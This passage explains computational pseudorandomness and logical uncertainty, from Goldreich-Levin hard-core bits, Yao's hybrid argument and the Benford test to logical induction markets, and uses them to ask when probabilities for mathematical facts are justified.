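A *one-way function* $f$ is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Some polynomial-time algorithm computes $f(x)$ from $x$, but if we choose $x$ at random and reveal only $f(x)$, every polynomial-time algorithm has a negligible chance of finding an input that $f$ maps to that value. Blum and Micali used powers modulo a prime. Computing $g^x \bmod p$ takes few steps even for large numbers, but recovering $x$ from the result, the *discrete logarithm* problem, seemed to take far too many steps to be practical.

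A one-way function can still reveal a lot about its input. For example, it could scramble half the bits of $x$ and copy out the rest. What we need is a *hard-core* bit, which is easy to compute from $x$ but which no polynomial-time algorithm can guess from $f(x)$ with a chance of success noticeably above 1/2. Goldreich and Levin (1989), in *A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions*, found one that works for every one-way function after a small change. Choose a second random string $r$ of the same length as $x$ and publish it along with $f(x)$. The bit is

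$$b(x, r) = x_1 r_1 + x_2 r_2 + \dots + x_n r_n \pmod 2.$$

The ones in $r$ pick out positions of $x$, and $b$ is 1 if $x$ has an odd number of ones there. With $x = 10110$ and $r = 01101$, the positions are 2, 3 and 5, where $x$ has 0, 1 and 0, so $b = 1$.

Suppose that $f$ never sends two inputs to the same value. Then $f(x)$ and $r$ determine $b$, so once they are public, a logically omniscient reasoner would give the correct value probability 1. But if $f$ is one-way, an efficient reasoner can't guess $b$ noticeably better than a coin toss would, so one half is a well-supported probability for this uncomputed fact.

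The proof turns a good guesser into a method for recovering $x$. Suppose that, for a given $x$, the guesser is right for 90% of the strings $r$. To find the $i$-th bit of $x$, the method picks a random $r$ and uses the guesser to predict $b(x, r)$, then flips the $i$-th bit of $r$ and predicts again. The two true values differ exactly when $x_i = 1$. Both guesses are right for at least 80% of the strings $r$, so a majority vote over many choices of $r$ gives $x_i$.

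This fails for a guesser that is right only 51% of the time, because at least one of the two guesses could be wrong in up to 98% of cases. Goldreich and Levin therefore build a list of candidates for $x$, one bit at a time. They extend every prefix on the list by a 0 and by a 1, then discard the extended prefixes that fit the guesser's answers too poorly. The list stays short because few strings can fit well. At most 2,500 full-length strings can agree with the same guesser 51% of the time. Computing $f$ on each remaining candidate then shows which one is $x$.

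If reversing $f$ takes about $s$ steps, Goldreich and Levin get a number of such bits proportional to $\log s$ that jointly look like coin tosses. They could not expect many more without further assumptions, since a one-way function may scramble only about $\log s$ bits of its input and output the rest unchanged.

### Why prediction covers every test

A *pseudorandom generator* is a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that stretches a short random string, the *seed* $s$, into a longer pseudorandom one. If $f$ is one-way and permutes the $n$-bit strings, and $b$ is a hard-core bit for it, then outputting $f(s)$ followed by $b(s)$ gives a pseudorandom string one bit longer than the seed. Blum and Micali gained many bits by applying $f$ repeatedly to the seed and outputting one hard-core bit from each result.

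An observer with unlimited time could tell such output from coin tosses. A generator that turns 100 bits into 200 has at most $2^{100}$ possible outputs, out of $2^{200}$ strings. Trying every seed would distinguish the two almost without error, but would take about $10^{30}$ runs of the generator.

Blum and Micali required only that no efficient algorithm predict the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than half the time. Yao proved that strings that pass this *next-bit test* also pass every efficient test. His proof replaces the bits with coin tosses one at a time, a technique called the *hybrid argument* that Goldwasser and Micali had introduced.

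Let $z_1 z_2 \dots z_m$ be the random string, and suppose that a distinguisher $D$ tells it from $m$ coin tosses with advantage $\varepsilon$. Let the hybrid $H_i$ consist of the first $i$ bits of $z$ followed by $m - i$ coin tosses, so that $H_0$ is all tosses and $H_m$ is $z$ itself. Write $p_i$ for the probability that $D$ outputs 1 on $H_i$. We can swap the outputs of $D$ if necessary so that $p_m$ is the larger of $p_0$ and $p_m$. Then

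$$(p_1 - p_0) + (p_2 - p_1) + \dots + (p_m - p_{m-1}) = p_m - p_0 = \varepsilon.$$

To predict bit $i$, read the first $i - 1$ bits, toss coins $c_i, \dots, c_m$ for the rest, and run $D$ on the result. If $D$ outputs 1, predict that $z_i$ equals $c_i$. Otherwise predict the opposite.

Half the time $c_i$ does equal $z_i$. The string then has the distribution of $H_i$, and $D$ outputs 1 with probability $p_i$. Over both cases together the string has the distribution of $H_{i-1}$, so when $c_i$ is wrong $D$ must output 1 with probability $2p_{i-1} - p_i$. The prediction is therefore correct with probability

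$$\tfrac12 p_i + \tfrac12\bigl(1 - (2p_{i-1} - p_i)\bigr) = \tfrac12 + (p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

If we choose $i$ at random, the predictor is right with average probability $1/2 + \varepsilon/m$. For a string of 1,000 bits and an advantage of 0.1, it is right 50.01% of the time. This edge is small, but dividing a noticeable advantage by a polynomial length can't make it negligible.

### Reading in another order

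Computable rules that read a sequence in any order can expose patterns that left-to-right rules miss. For pseudorandom strings of polynomial length, order matters much less. Suppose a predictor reads the bits in any order and then guesses an unread bit correctly with probability $1/2 + \delta$. Running it on a complete string and checking its guess gives a distinguisher with advantage $\delta$, because on fair tosses the guess is right exactly half the time. By the hybrid argument, some left-to-right predictor then has an average advantage of at least $\delta/m$. So no reading order gives a noticeable advantage unless reading from left to right does.

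Blum and Micali's generator depends on this. It applies $b$ to the seed $s$, then to $f(s)$, $f(f(s))$ and so on, and outputs the resulting bits in reverse order. Reversal makes the proof easy because someone who predicts $b(s)$ from the bits before it in the output could also guess $b(s)$ from $f(s)$ alone, since $f(s)$ is enough to compute those bits. That would contradict the choice of $b$ as a hard-core bit. Once Yao's theorem applies, the original order is equally safe, since a distinguisher can reverse a string before testing it.

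A seemingly harder case is the block that consists of $f(x)$ followed by $x$, where $f$ is a one-way permutation of the $n$-bit strings. Anyone who reads $x$ first can compute all of $f(x)$. A left-to-right reader sees $f(x)$ first, which looks like coin tosses, and can't invert $f$ to find $x$. Only the reader who starts with $x$ seems able to predict anything.

But the left-to-right reader can predict the end of the block. When 20 bits of $x$ are still unread, the reader can compute $f$ for each of the roughly one million possible completions and keep the one that matches. For $n = 1{,}000$, a gambler who does this can double their capital 20 times, whereas one who reads $x$ first can double it 1,000 times.

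The hybrid argument leads to the same weak spot. Its distinguisher checks whether the first half equals $f$ of the second half. If the last $k$ bits are coin tosses, this check succeeds with probability $2^{-k}$, so the resulting predictor gains 1/2 on the last bit, 1/4 on the bit before it, 1/8 on the bit before that, and almost nothing over the rest of the block. Reading order affects how much a gambler can win on this block, but both gamblers have an edge.

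Order does matter when a table is too long to read through, because a tester reading from left to right would never get past the beginning. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, in *How to Construct Random Functions*, therefore let the tester choose which entries to look up. Their construction uses a generator that doubles the length of its seed. To find the entry at a $k$-bit position, they run the generator $k$ times, each time keeping the left or right half of its output according to the next bit of the position. A 100-bit seed gives a table of $2^{100}$ entries, any of which takes 100 runs to compute. If the generator is sound, no efficient tester can tell the table from a random one, whichever entries it looks up.

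### Comparison with stochastic sequences

Both standards limit the observer's time, but they differ in what they test and what they tolerate.

| | Time-bounded stochasticity | Computational indistinguishability |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | One infinite sequence | A distribution over strings at each size |
| Requires | The same limiting frequency in every selection | A negligible advantage at each large size |
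| Test class | Selection rules within a time limit | All polynomial-time algorithms |
| Assumptions needed for examples | None, if the terms take longer to compute than the rules may run | One-way functions, if an efficient algorithm has to produce the samples |
| Ville-type flaw | Can survive | Can't survive |
| Exceptions that are easy to spot | Not allowed if there are infinitely many | Allowed if their total probability is negligible |
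| Probability for a single instance | None, until someone places it in a sequence | Yes for a random draw, no for a named instance |

A distribution over strings with Ville's flaw, where the ones never fall behind the zeros, is easy to distinguish from fair coin tosses. A fair coin shows this pattern over 100 tosses only about 8% of the time, so a distinguisher that tests for it has an advantage of 0.92. By the hybrid argument, some predictor then guesses the next bit correctly at least 50.9% of the time, on average over the 100 positions. One obvious strategy is to predict a one whenever the counts are equal.

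The coins with a fading bias also fail. The six million tosses in interval 100 give about 60,000 more ones than the three million expected from a fair coin. That excess is 49 standard deviations, and counting the ones takes little time. A distinguisher tests each size separately, so it doesn't matter that the bias disappears in the limit.

On the other hand, stochasticity is stricter than computational indistinguishability about rare exceptions. The Liouville function $\lambda(N)$ is not stochastic, because it is always $+1$ on perfect squares. But if we draw $N$ at random from the $n$-bit numbers, it is a square with probability only about $2^{-n/2}$, so checking for squares gives a distinguisher a negligible advantage. Even if nobody could guess $\lambda(N)$ better than chance for a random $N$, a probability of one half would be wrong when $N$ is a square.

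The two standards agree when someone actually draws the instances. Suppose we draw a fresh $x$ and $r$ for each size $n$, publish $f(x)$ and $r$, and add $b(x, r)$ to a sequence. A polynomial-time rule can use the published strings and all the earlier bits to decide which bits to select. Its expected bias at size $n$ is negligible, so it is below $1/n^2$ for all large enough $n$, and its sum over all sizes is finite. Therefore, with probability 1, the frequency of ones in every infinite selection is 1/2.

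### How safe the assumption is

Goldreich notes that some very different distributions can be proved computationally indistinguishable without any unproved assumption, but no efficient algorithm can sample both. For example, if $2^{n/2}$ strings of length $n$ are chosen at random, every small test will almost certainly accept about the same fraction of them as of all strings of length $n$. Finding such a set by brute force takes doubly exponential time, and the set passes the tests only because the search is too slow for them to reproduce. The computable stochastic sequences in the diagonal construction pass their tests for the same reason.

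Efficient algorithms can sample from two very different but computationally indistinguishable distributions only if one-way functions exist. Conversely, Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved that any one-way function yields a pseudorandom generator. But nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Their existence would imply $P \neq NP$, because checking whether a one-way function $f$ maps a proposed input to a given output is fast, and if $P = NP$, finding such an input would be fast too. $P \neq NP$ might not imply that one-way functions exist, since a problem can be hard in rare cases but easy for a random input.

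Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, described $P$ versus $NP$ as still unsolved on November 28, 2026. A few days earlier, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the chance that $P \neq NP$ at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a standard problem in logic needs exponential time. He raised it by a point after both companies proved an algebraic analogue of $P \neq NP$. This is what Good called a dynamic probability, and it doesn't come from a frequency or a random draw.

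One candidate one-way function can fail even if others are sound. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected cryptographic systems, but said that the newer post-quantum standards are unaffected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring, and elliptic-curve systems depend on the difficulty of a variant of the discrete logarithm problem.

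Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses have always existed. This matters for probabilities because the definition of a hard-core bit covers every efficient algorithm, including undiscovered ones. If Blum and Micali's version of the discrete logarithm problem turned out to be easy, their generator's output would never have been pseudorandom. Yet betting on its bits at even odds in 1982 would not have been unreasonable. We could restrict the standard to algorithms that the reasoner knows or could find in time, but then we would also have to specify how much searching to expect. Time-bounded stochasticity has the same difficulty because it also covers rules that nobody has thought of.

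### Where the seed comes from

The main obstacle to applying the definition to belief about mathematics is that it requires a random draw. No fixed string can be pseudorandom, however hard it is to compute. A distinguisher that outputs the first bit of its input will output 1 with probability 0 or 1 on a fixed string and with probability 1/2 on coin tosses, so its advantage is exactly 1/2. A digit of pi is a fixed string of length one, so the definition distinguishes it from a coin toss for the same reason that coherence rules out giving it a probability of one half.

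More computing time to produce the strings doesn't help, and a seed of a few coin tosses is too short. If the seed has $c \log_2 n$ bits for some constant $c$, there are at most $n^c$ possible outputs, and a distinguisher can list them all. So the seed must grow faster than any constant multiple of $\log n$.

For the hard-core bit $b(x, r)$, the probability of one half comes from the coin tosses that chose $x$ and $r$. It was an ordinary probability before anyone published $f(x)$, and the one-way assumption implies that an efficient reasoner can't improve on it noticeably after seeing $f(x)$ and $r$. Computational difficulty thus preserves a probability that the reasoner already had. The digits of pi don't come from coin tosses, so the reasoner has no earlier probability for them that difficulty could preserve.

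One response is to randomize the question by drawing a 333-bit number $N$ at random and offering a bet on the $N$-th binary digit of pi. Even odds are reasonable for this bet if no efficient test can distinguish $N$ paired with its digit from $N$ paired with a coin toss. But Savage's difficulty concerns a particular digit. The position $10^{100}$ also has 333 bits, but the chance of drawing it is about 1 in $10^{100}$. An algorithm that could compute the digits only at powers of ten would have almost no advantage on a random position, yet it would settle a bet on the digit at position $10^{100}$.

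The reasoner could treat the named position as if it were drawn from a distribution, but the answer may then depend on which distribution is chosen. If we draw $N$ from all the 333-bit numbers, even odds on $\lambda(N)$ may be reasonable. If we draw from the squares among them, $\lambda(N)$ is always $+1$. The number $10^{100}$ belongs to both sets, and the definition of indistinguishability doesn't specify which to use. Here the squares are the obvious choice because we know the value of $\lambda$ on them, but nobody knows whether the positions in pi that are powers of ten are special.

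Shen's *Randomness Tests* traces a similar gap to probability theory, which has no concept of an individual random object. In that theory, all strings of $n$ fair tosses are equally likely, and none is more random than another. Kolmogorov complexity does apply to individual strings, and Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass connected it to cryptography using a version that counts only programs that finish within a time limit. As Quanta Magazine reported, they proved that one-way functions exist exactly when this version is hard to compute, in a specific sense. The difficulty they require is for strings drawn at random, so the theorem does not give a probability for any particular string.

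Later theories of optimal estimators and outcome indistinguishability begin with a stated distribution over questions. A stochastic sequence needs no random draw, because its other terms determine the frequency, but someone still has to choose which facts to include.

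## 2015: irreducible patterns and the Benford test

In 2015 Garrabrant and colleagues made the first direct use of a time-bounded form of stochasticity to justify probabilities for mathematical sentences. They worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley. They wrote an algorithm that chooses which facts belong in the sequence, a choice that stochasticity otherwise leaves to a person.

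Garrabrant and colleagues start from a numbered list $\phi_1, \phi_2, \phi_3, \dots$ of all sentences in the language of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough for almost all of mathematics. A machine $M$ receives a number $N$ and must give a probability for $\phi_N$ before a deadline. In earlier proposals, a machine could revise its estimates forever and was judged only on the values they converged to. By that measure, a plain search through all possible proofs does perfectly on every sentence that ZFC can prove or disprove, so the measure can't be used to decide what to believe while the search is still running. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore give the machine one attempt at each sentence and judge it on infinite sequences of ever harder sentences.

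### First digits of enormous numbers

Benford's law describes the first digits of numbers in many collections, such as street addresses and tables of physical constants. The digit $d$ comes first with frequency $\log_{10}(1 + 1/d)$, which is about 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. The powers of 3 obey this law in the limit. The number $3^n$ begins with 1 exactly when the fractional part of $n \log_{10} 3$ is less than $\log_{10} 2 \approx 0.30103$. Since $\log_{10} 3$ is irrational, a theorem of Hermann Weyl implies that these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 (Berger and Hill 2020, *The mathematics of Benford's law*).

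The Benford test uses powers of 3 that are much too large to calculate. Let $3\uparrow^1 k$ mean $3^k$, and build each later operation by repeating the one before it:

$$3\uparrow^n 1 = 3, \qquad 3\uparrow^n k = 3\uparrow^{n-1}\bigl(3\uparrow^n (k-1)\bigr).$$

In Knuth's up-arrow notation, $3\uparrow^1 3$ is 27 and $3\uparrow^2 3$ is $3^{27}$, or 7,625,597,484,987. $3\uparrow^3 3$ is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each one the exponent of the three below it. Finding the first digit of $3^E$ from the fractional part of $E \log_{10} 3$ requires about as many digits of $\log_{10} 3$ as $E$ has. For $3\uparrow^3 3$, $E$ is itself a tower of 7,625,597,484,986 threes. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know the first digit of $3\uparrow^3 3$.

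A machine passes the test if the probability it gives to "the first digit of $3\uparrow^n 3$ is 1" approaches $\log_{10} 2$ as $n$ grows. A program that always answers 0.30103 would pass, so the challenge is to write one that arrives at this number without having it built in.

The right overall frequency would not be enough to justify the answer. Among the first billion powers of 3, the number that begin with 1 matches Benford's prediction to within one, according to *The Surprising Accuracy of Benford's Law in Mathematics* (2019). A coin with the same bias would typically miss by about 14,500. Yet the first digits follow an obvious pattern. They start 3, 9, 2, 8, 2, 7, 2, 6, 1, 5, 1, 5, and a power that begins with 1 is always followed by one that begins with 3, 4 or 5. He, Hildebrand and colleagues proved in *Complexity of Leading Digit Sequences* (2018) that only $6n + 3$ different blocks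 of $n$ consecutive digits ever occur. For blocks of ten, 63 of about 3.5 billion conceivable blocks occur. A rule can also compute the first digit of $3^n$ quickly, even when $n$ has a hundred digits, and select only the powers that begin with 1. Someone who has had a moment to calculate the first digit of $3^{1000}$ should not give a probability of 0.301 that it is 1.

The test originally had a smaller flaw of this kind. Garrabrant's first version, in a series of posts called *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, used the numbers $n\uparrow^n n$, where the base also grows. If $n$ is a power of 10, so is $n\uparrow^n n$, and its first digit is 1. These exceptions are rare, but a simple rule can pick them out, so Garrabrant had to require a different answer for them. Fixing the base at 3 removed the problem.

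### The definition

Garrabrant and colleagues call a set of sentences an *irreducible pattern* if its truth values look like tosses of a biased coin to every fast selection rule. Let $T(N)$ be the time limit, which can be anything from $N$ itself up to $3\uparrow^k N$ for a fixed $k$. Let $S$ be an infinite set of sentence numbers such that ZFC proves or disproves every sentence in the set, and some program can tell within time $T(N)$ whether $N$ is in $S$. A selection rule is a program $W$, written in $K(W)$ bits, that selects the members $N$ of $S$ that it accepts within time $T(N)$. Let $r(m, W)$ be the proportion of provable sentences among the first $m$ that $W$ selects. Then $S$ is an irreducible pattern with probability $p$ if there is a constant $c$ such that

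$$|r(m, W) - p| < \frac{c\,K(W)\sqrt{\log \log m}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

for every rule $W$ and every $m \ge 3$ for which $W$ selects at least $m$ sentences.

The factor $1/\sqrt{m}$ is the usual rate at which the frequency in $m$ coin tosses approaches its limit. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a coin strays slightly further than this infinitely often, and $\sqrt{\log\log m}$ allows for it. That factor hardly grows: with natural logarithms, it is 1.6 for a million sentences and 2.3 for $10^{100}$. The constant $c$ covers irregularities near the start of the sequence. The length $K(W)$ gives complicated rules more room, because there are so many of them that some will select an unusual run of truths by luck. With $c = 1$, the bound works out as follows:

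| Sentences selected | Rule of 10 bits | Rule of 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 0.149 | 1.49 |
| $10^6$ | 0.0162 | 0.162 |
| $10^8$ | 0.00171 | 0.0171 |

Two proportions can't differ by more than 1, so the 100-bit rule is unrestricted over its first ten thousand selections. After a hundred million selections, its frequency must be within two percentage points of $p$.

MWC stochasticity requires only that each rule's frequency converge to $p$, while an irreducible pattern must also converge at a minimum rate. This excludes some sequences that are stochastic even for rules that read in any order, such as the coins with a fading bias. By the end of interval $r$, there have been about $1.5r^4$ tosses, and the frequency of ones is still about $1.33/r$ above one half. The bound for the rule that selects everything has by then shrunk to roughly a constant times $1/r^2$, so the sequence violates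 it for every choice of $c$. Stochasticity therefore does not imply irreducibility, although Garrabrant and colleagues say in a footnote that they believe any reasonable definition drawn from algorithmic randomness would. Their belief is plausible for definitions based on betting.

In other ways the new condition is weaker than MWC stochasticity. Its rules have a time limit and receive only the number $N$, so they must compute the truth of any earlier sentences they use within that limit, whereas Church's rules are given the earlier terms. The condition also allows the kind of flaw that Ville found. Suppose a coin's bias towards "one" at toss $n$ is $\sqrt{(\log\log n)/n}$. This bias fades fast enough to stay within the bound for a larger $c$, but it adds up to more than the coin's random swings, so from some point on the ones are always ahead. This leniency does no harm here because, as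 Garrabrant points out in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, the definition only has to be a necessary condition for looking like a coin, and a theorem about all irreducible patterns covers more sequences if the definition is lenient. Vanessa Kosoy gave an average-case analogue of the definition in *Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test*.

### Why coin tosses pass

If independent tosses of a coin with bias $p$ decided which sentences in $S$ were provable, $S$ would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm for a single rule, but one constant $c$ has to work for infinitely many rules.

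We measure how far a rule's count of truths strays from its expected value in units of $\sqrt{m \log\log m}$. For any small $\varepsilon$, there is a distance that the count exceeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. To stray about twice as far, the count must cover that distance and then cover it again with fresh tosses, which has probability at most $\varepsilon^2$. Repeating this argument shows that the probability of straying $2^\ell$ times as far is at most $\varepsilon^{2^\ell}$.

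The factor $K(W)$ gives a rule with at least $2^\ell$ bits this much extra room. There are at most $4^{2^\ell}$ rules with between $2^\ell$ and $2^{\ell+1}$ bits, so the probability that any rule of any length breaks the bound is at most

$$\sum_{\ell \ge 0} (4\varepsilon)^{2^\ell}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the sum is about 0.042. As $c$ grows, $\varepsilon$ and the sum both shrink to zero, so with probability 1 some finite $c$ works.

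### An algorithm that finds the class

A machine passes the *generalised* Benford test if its probabilities approach $p$ along every irreducible pattern, whatever $p$ is. Garrabrant and colleagues first tried sampling programs that had answered every earlier question correctly and using them to answer the next one, but this approach probably fails. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* considers a program that must say whether two Benford sentences have the same truth value before it has time to settle either. If both are true with probability 0.301, they agree with probability $0.301^2 + 0.699^2 \approx 0.58$, so 58% of the surviving programs guess that they agree. Later, the programs have time to work out that the easier sentence is true. To keep a perfect record, each must now give the harder sentence whichever answer fits its own earlier guess, so 58% of them call it true, when the right figure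 is 30%. Selecting programs for being right on all the questions together distorts their frequencies on the separate classes.

The algorithm that works scores each class on its own. Given $N$, it goes through every probability $P$ of the form $j/N$ and every pair of programs $X$ and $Y$ that are shorter than $\log N$ bits and accept $N$ in time. $X$ stands for a class that might justify $P$, and $Y$ for a class that might discredit it. For each combination, the algorithm does the following:

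1. It lists the sentences up to $N$ that both $X$ and $Y$ accept.
2. It takes them in order and spends $T(N)$ steps on each, looking for a proof or a disproof. It stops at the first sentence that it can't settle.
3. It counts the settled sentences, $Q$, and the proportion of them that are provable, $F$.
4. It computes the score

$$B = \max\left(K(X),\ \frac{|F - P|\sqrt{Q}}{K(Y)\sqrt{\log\log Q}}\right).$$

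Lower scores are better. For each $P$ and each challenger $Y$, the algorithm keeps the $X$ with the lowest score. It then takes the highest of these scores for each $P$ across all challengers, and outputs the $P$ for which this highest score is lowest.

Suppose a 50-bit program recognises a class that contains $\phi_N$, and 30% of the ten billion settled sentences in it are true. If this class is used to test $P = 0.5$, and $X$ is a class that contains it, the second term of the score is $0.2 \times 10^5 / (50 \times 1.77) \approx 226$. For $P = 0.3$ the term is close to zero, so the score is roughly the length of $X$, perhaps 40 bits. With only a million settled sentences, the term for $P = 0.5$ would be about 2.5, too little to matter. The term $K(X)$ keeps the algorithm from choosing a bad probability on the basis of a class tailored to the sentence, since a program that singles out a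 few favourable sentences is usually long.

Stopping at the first unsettled sentence prevents a bias, though it may seem wasteful. If an equation has a solution, a proof of this may be very short, because one example is enough, while a proof that an equation has no solution may be long. A learner that counted every sentence it could settle would therefore include far too many true ones.

### Why it passes

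Let $S$ be an irreducible pattern with probability $p$, let $Z$ be the program that recognises it, and let $N$ be in $S$. The proof uses $Z$ once as a defender and once as a challenger.

The sentences that $Z$ shares with any challenger $Y$ are the ones that $Y$ selects from $S$. The definition keeps their frequency close to $p$, so when $Z$ is paired with the $P$ just below $p$, the score stays below some constant $C$ that doesn't depend on $Y$ or $N$. The worst score of the algorithm's output is no higher, so it is below $C$ too.

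Suppose $P$ differs from $p$ by at least $\varepsilon$ and $Z$ challenges it. Any defender $X$ of at least $C$ bits scores at least $C$ from its length alone. Only finitely many programs are shorter, and each of them that still matters for large $N$ selects infinitely many sentences from $S$, whose frequency approaches $p$. For these programs, the gap $|F - P|$ therefore stays near or above $\varepsilon$ while $Q$ grows, and the score eventually exceeds $C$. So once $N$ is large enough, the algorithm can't output a $P$ that is wrong by $\varepsilon$ or more.

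The argument also shows why the generalised test's requirements never conflict. If two irreducible patterns share infinitely many sentences, each one's recogniser is a selection rule for the other, so both patterns must have the same probability. This partly answers the reference class problem, the question of which group of similar cases should supply the frequency. It works only in the limit, because two patterns with different probabilities can still share any finite number of sentences.

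### Time, coherence and undecidable sentences

The algorithm takes up to about $R(N) = T(N)\,N^4 \log T(N)$ steps, because it runs through about $N$ values each for $P$, $X$, $Y$ and the earlier sentence. If $T(N) = N^2$, the thousandth sentence takes about $2 \times 10^{19}$ steps, or more than 600 years at a billion steps per second. Garrabrant and colleagues say the running time is impractical.

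The gap between $T$ and $R$ causes a more basic problem. Suppose the truth values in some class look like coin tosses to every rule that runs in time $T$, but a machine can work them out in time $R$. The generalised test lets the machine use time $R$ but still requires it to answer $p$. A machine that used the extra time to settle each sentence, and correctly answered 0 or 1, would fail. Stochasticity can justify a probability only if the rules have as much time as the reasoner.

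The algorithm is also not designed to be coherent, so outside irreducible patterns its probabilities for a sentence and its negation need not add up to 1. Its probabilities do approach 1 along the sequence $\psi$, not-not-$\psi$, not-not-not-not-$\psi$ and so on whenever ZFC proves $\psi$, since those sentences form a pattern with $p = 1$. If ZFC neither proves nor disproves $\psi$, the probabilities might never converge. The 2015 preprint ends with the question of whether some machine can pass the generalised test and also converge to coherent probabilities. Garrabrant recalls in *History of the Development of Logical Induction* that he found a way to do both in February 2016.

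The rule about stopping at unsettled sentences was part of the difficulty, because a single undecidable sentence near the start of a class stops the count for that class forever. *Benford Test with Gaps* considers sequences in which some sentences are undecidable, and proves that one natural demand on them is impossible to meet. If a third of the sentences are provable, a third disprovable and a third undecidable, in no discernible order, we might want the machine's probabilities to approach 1/2, the share of truths among the decidable ones. But the $n$-th sentence in the last group could instead be one that is provable if the machine gives at least $n$ probabilities below 3/5, and undecidable otherwise. If the machine goes below 3/5 only finitely often, almost all of this group is undecidable, so the machine's probabilities should approach 1/2, which would take them below 3/5 infinitely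 often. If it goes below 3/5 infinitely often, the whole group is provable, so the machine's probabilities should approach 2/3, which would keep them above 3/5 from some point on. Garrabrant proposed requiring only that the probabilities approach the range from 1/3 to 2/3, but knew of no algorithm that did this.

### Can the reasoner tell?

Nobody has proved that the Benford sentences form an irreducible pattern, or even that 30.1% of them are true. Berger and Hill note that no theory can decide whether Benford's law holds for the sequence 1, 2, 5, 26, 677, in which each term is the square of the last plus 1. Cai, Hildebrand and Li (2018) say in *A Local Benford Law for a Class of Arithmetic Sequences* that the law is also unproved for $2^{2^n}$. Garrabrant and colleagues don't think the conjecture matters much, because any sequence that obeys the law and grows fast enough would serve as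 an example. Such a sequence would have to grow very fast, though. Each term of $2^{2^n}$ is the square of the one before, so if the law holds there, half of the terms that come after a term beginning with 1 also begin with 1, rather than 30.1%.

Any finite record of truth values fits the definition if $c$ is large enough, so no amount of calculation can confirm or rule out that a set is an irreducible pattern. The algorithm outputs a probability for every sentence without indicating whether the sentence belongs to such a pattern. The theorem guarantees only that the probabilities will approach $p$ for sentences that do.

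The theorem also doesn't say how long this takes. For the Benford sentences, the guarantee depends on how many of them the algorithm has settled. With $T(N) = N^2$, it would not settle the sentence about $3\uparrow^3 3$ until $N$ was the size of a power tower. Until then it has settled only the sentences about 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, and neither number begins with 1. People who answer 0.301 rely on the theorem about ordinary powers of 3. The algorithm's guarantee doesn't cover that inference, because the ordinary powers are not an irreducible pattern.

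## 2016 to 2023: agents that learn the frequency

The probabilities from the 2015 algorithm need not converge or be coherent. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) fixed both problems with a single condition about betting. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer later adapted the idea to agents that make decisions. Both theories use a time-bounded form of stochasticity to specify when an agent should base its estimates on a frequency.

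### A market in mathematical sentences

Suppose every mathematical sentence has a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day a reasoner posts a price for every share and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 30 cents expresses a probability of 0.3. Meanwhile, a slow *deductive process* settles more and more sentences, for example by listing on day $n$ every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

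A *trader* is an algorithm that places orders in this market. On day $n$ it has time polynomial in $n$ to write down its orders, whose sizes may depend on all prices up to and including that day's. The sizes must change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could profit at every price on a sentence such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", by buying shares of it at any price below 50 cents and selling them at any other price. A continuous strategy that buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between.

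Many shares are still unsettled on any day, so the value of a trader's holdings is uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of truth values that agrees with the theorems listed so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, over all days and all these assignments, has a lower limit but no upper limit. For example, if the price of "$1 + 1 = 2$" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can exploit the market by buying one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears and gains 50 cents a day after that. A *logical inductor* is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

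If a market paid out only on proofs, its prices would reflect whether a sentence can be proved rather than whether it is true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that valuing shares across these assignments lets unprovable sentences keep a price above zero, while the prices of a sentence and its negation still add up to a dollar.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can run such a market. The algorithm pools the traders in a common fund, limits what each can lose, and searches every day for prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing. The diagonal construction also uses a common fund, but to choose the terms of a sequence rather than prices. In a logical inductor, the price of every sentence converges, since otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices satisfy the laws of probability.

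### When prices approach a frequency

Take a sequence of sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \phi_3, \dots$ that an algorithm can write down in polynomial time, each of which the axioms prove or refute. Let $x_i$ be 1 if $\phi_i$ is true and 0 if it is false. A *divergent weighting* gives each sentence a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, with an infinite total. If every weight is 0 or 1, the weighting is an ordinary selection of infinitely many terms. A weighting is *generable from the market* if a polynomial-time algorithm can write each $w_n$ as a continuous formula in the prices up to day $n$. The sequence is *pseudorandom with frequency $p$* if

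$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n} = p$$

for every divergent weighting that is generable from the market. This is time-bounded stochasticity with two changes. Selection can be partial, and a rule sees the market's prices instead of the earlier terms.

If a sequence is pseudorandom with frequency $p$, the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ approaches $p$ as $n$ grows. A proof or disproof of $\phi_n$ may not appear until long after day $n$, but when it does, the price moves towards 1 or 0.

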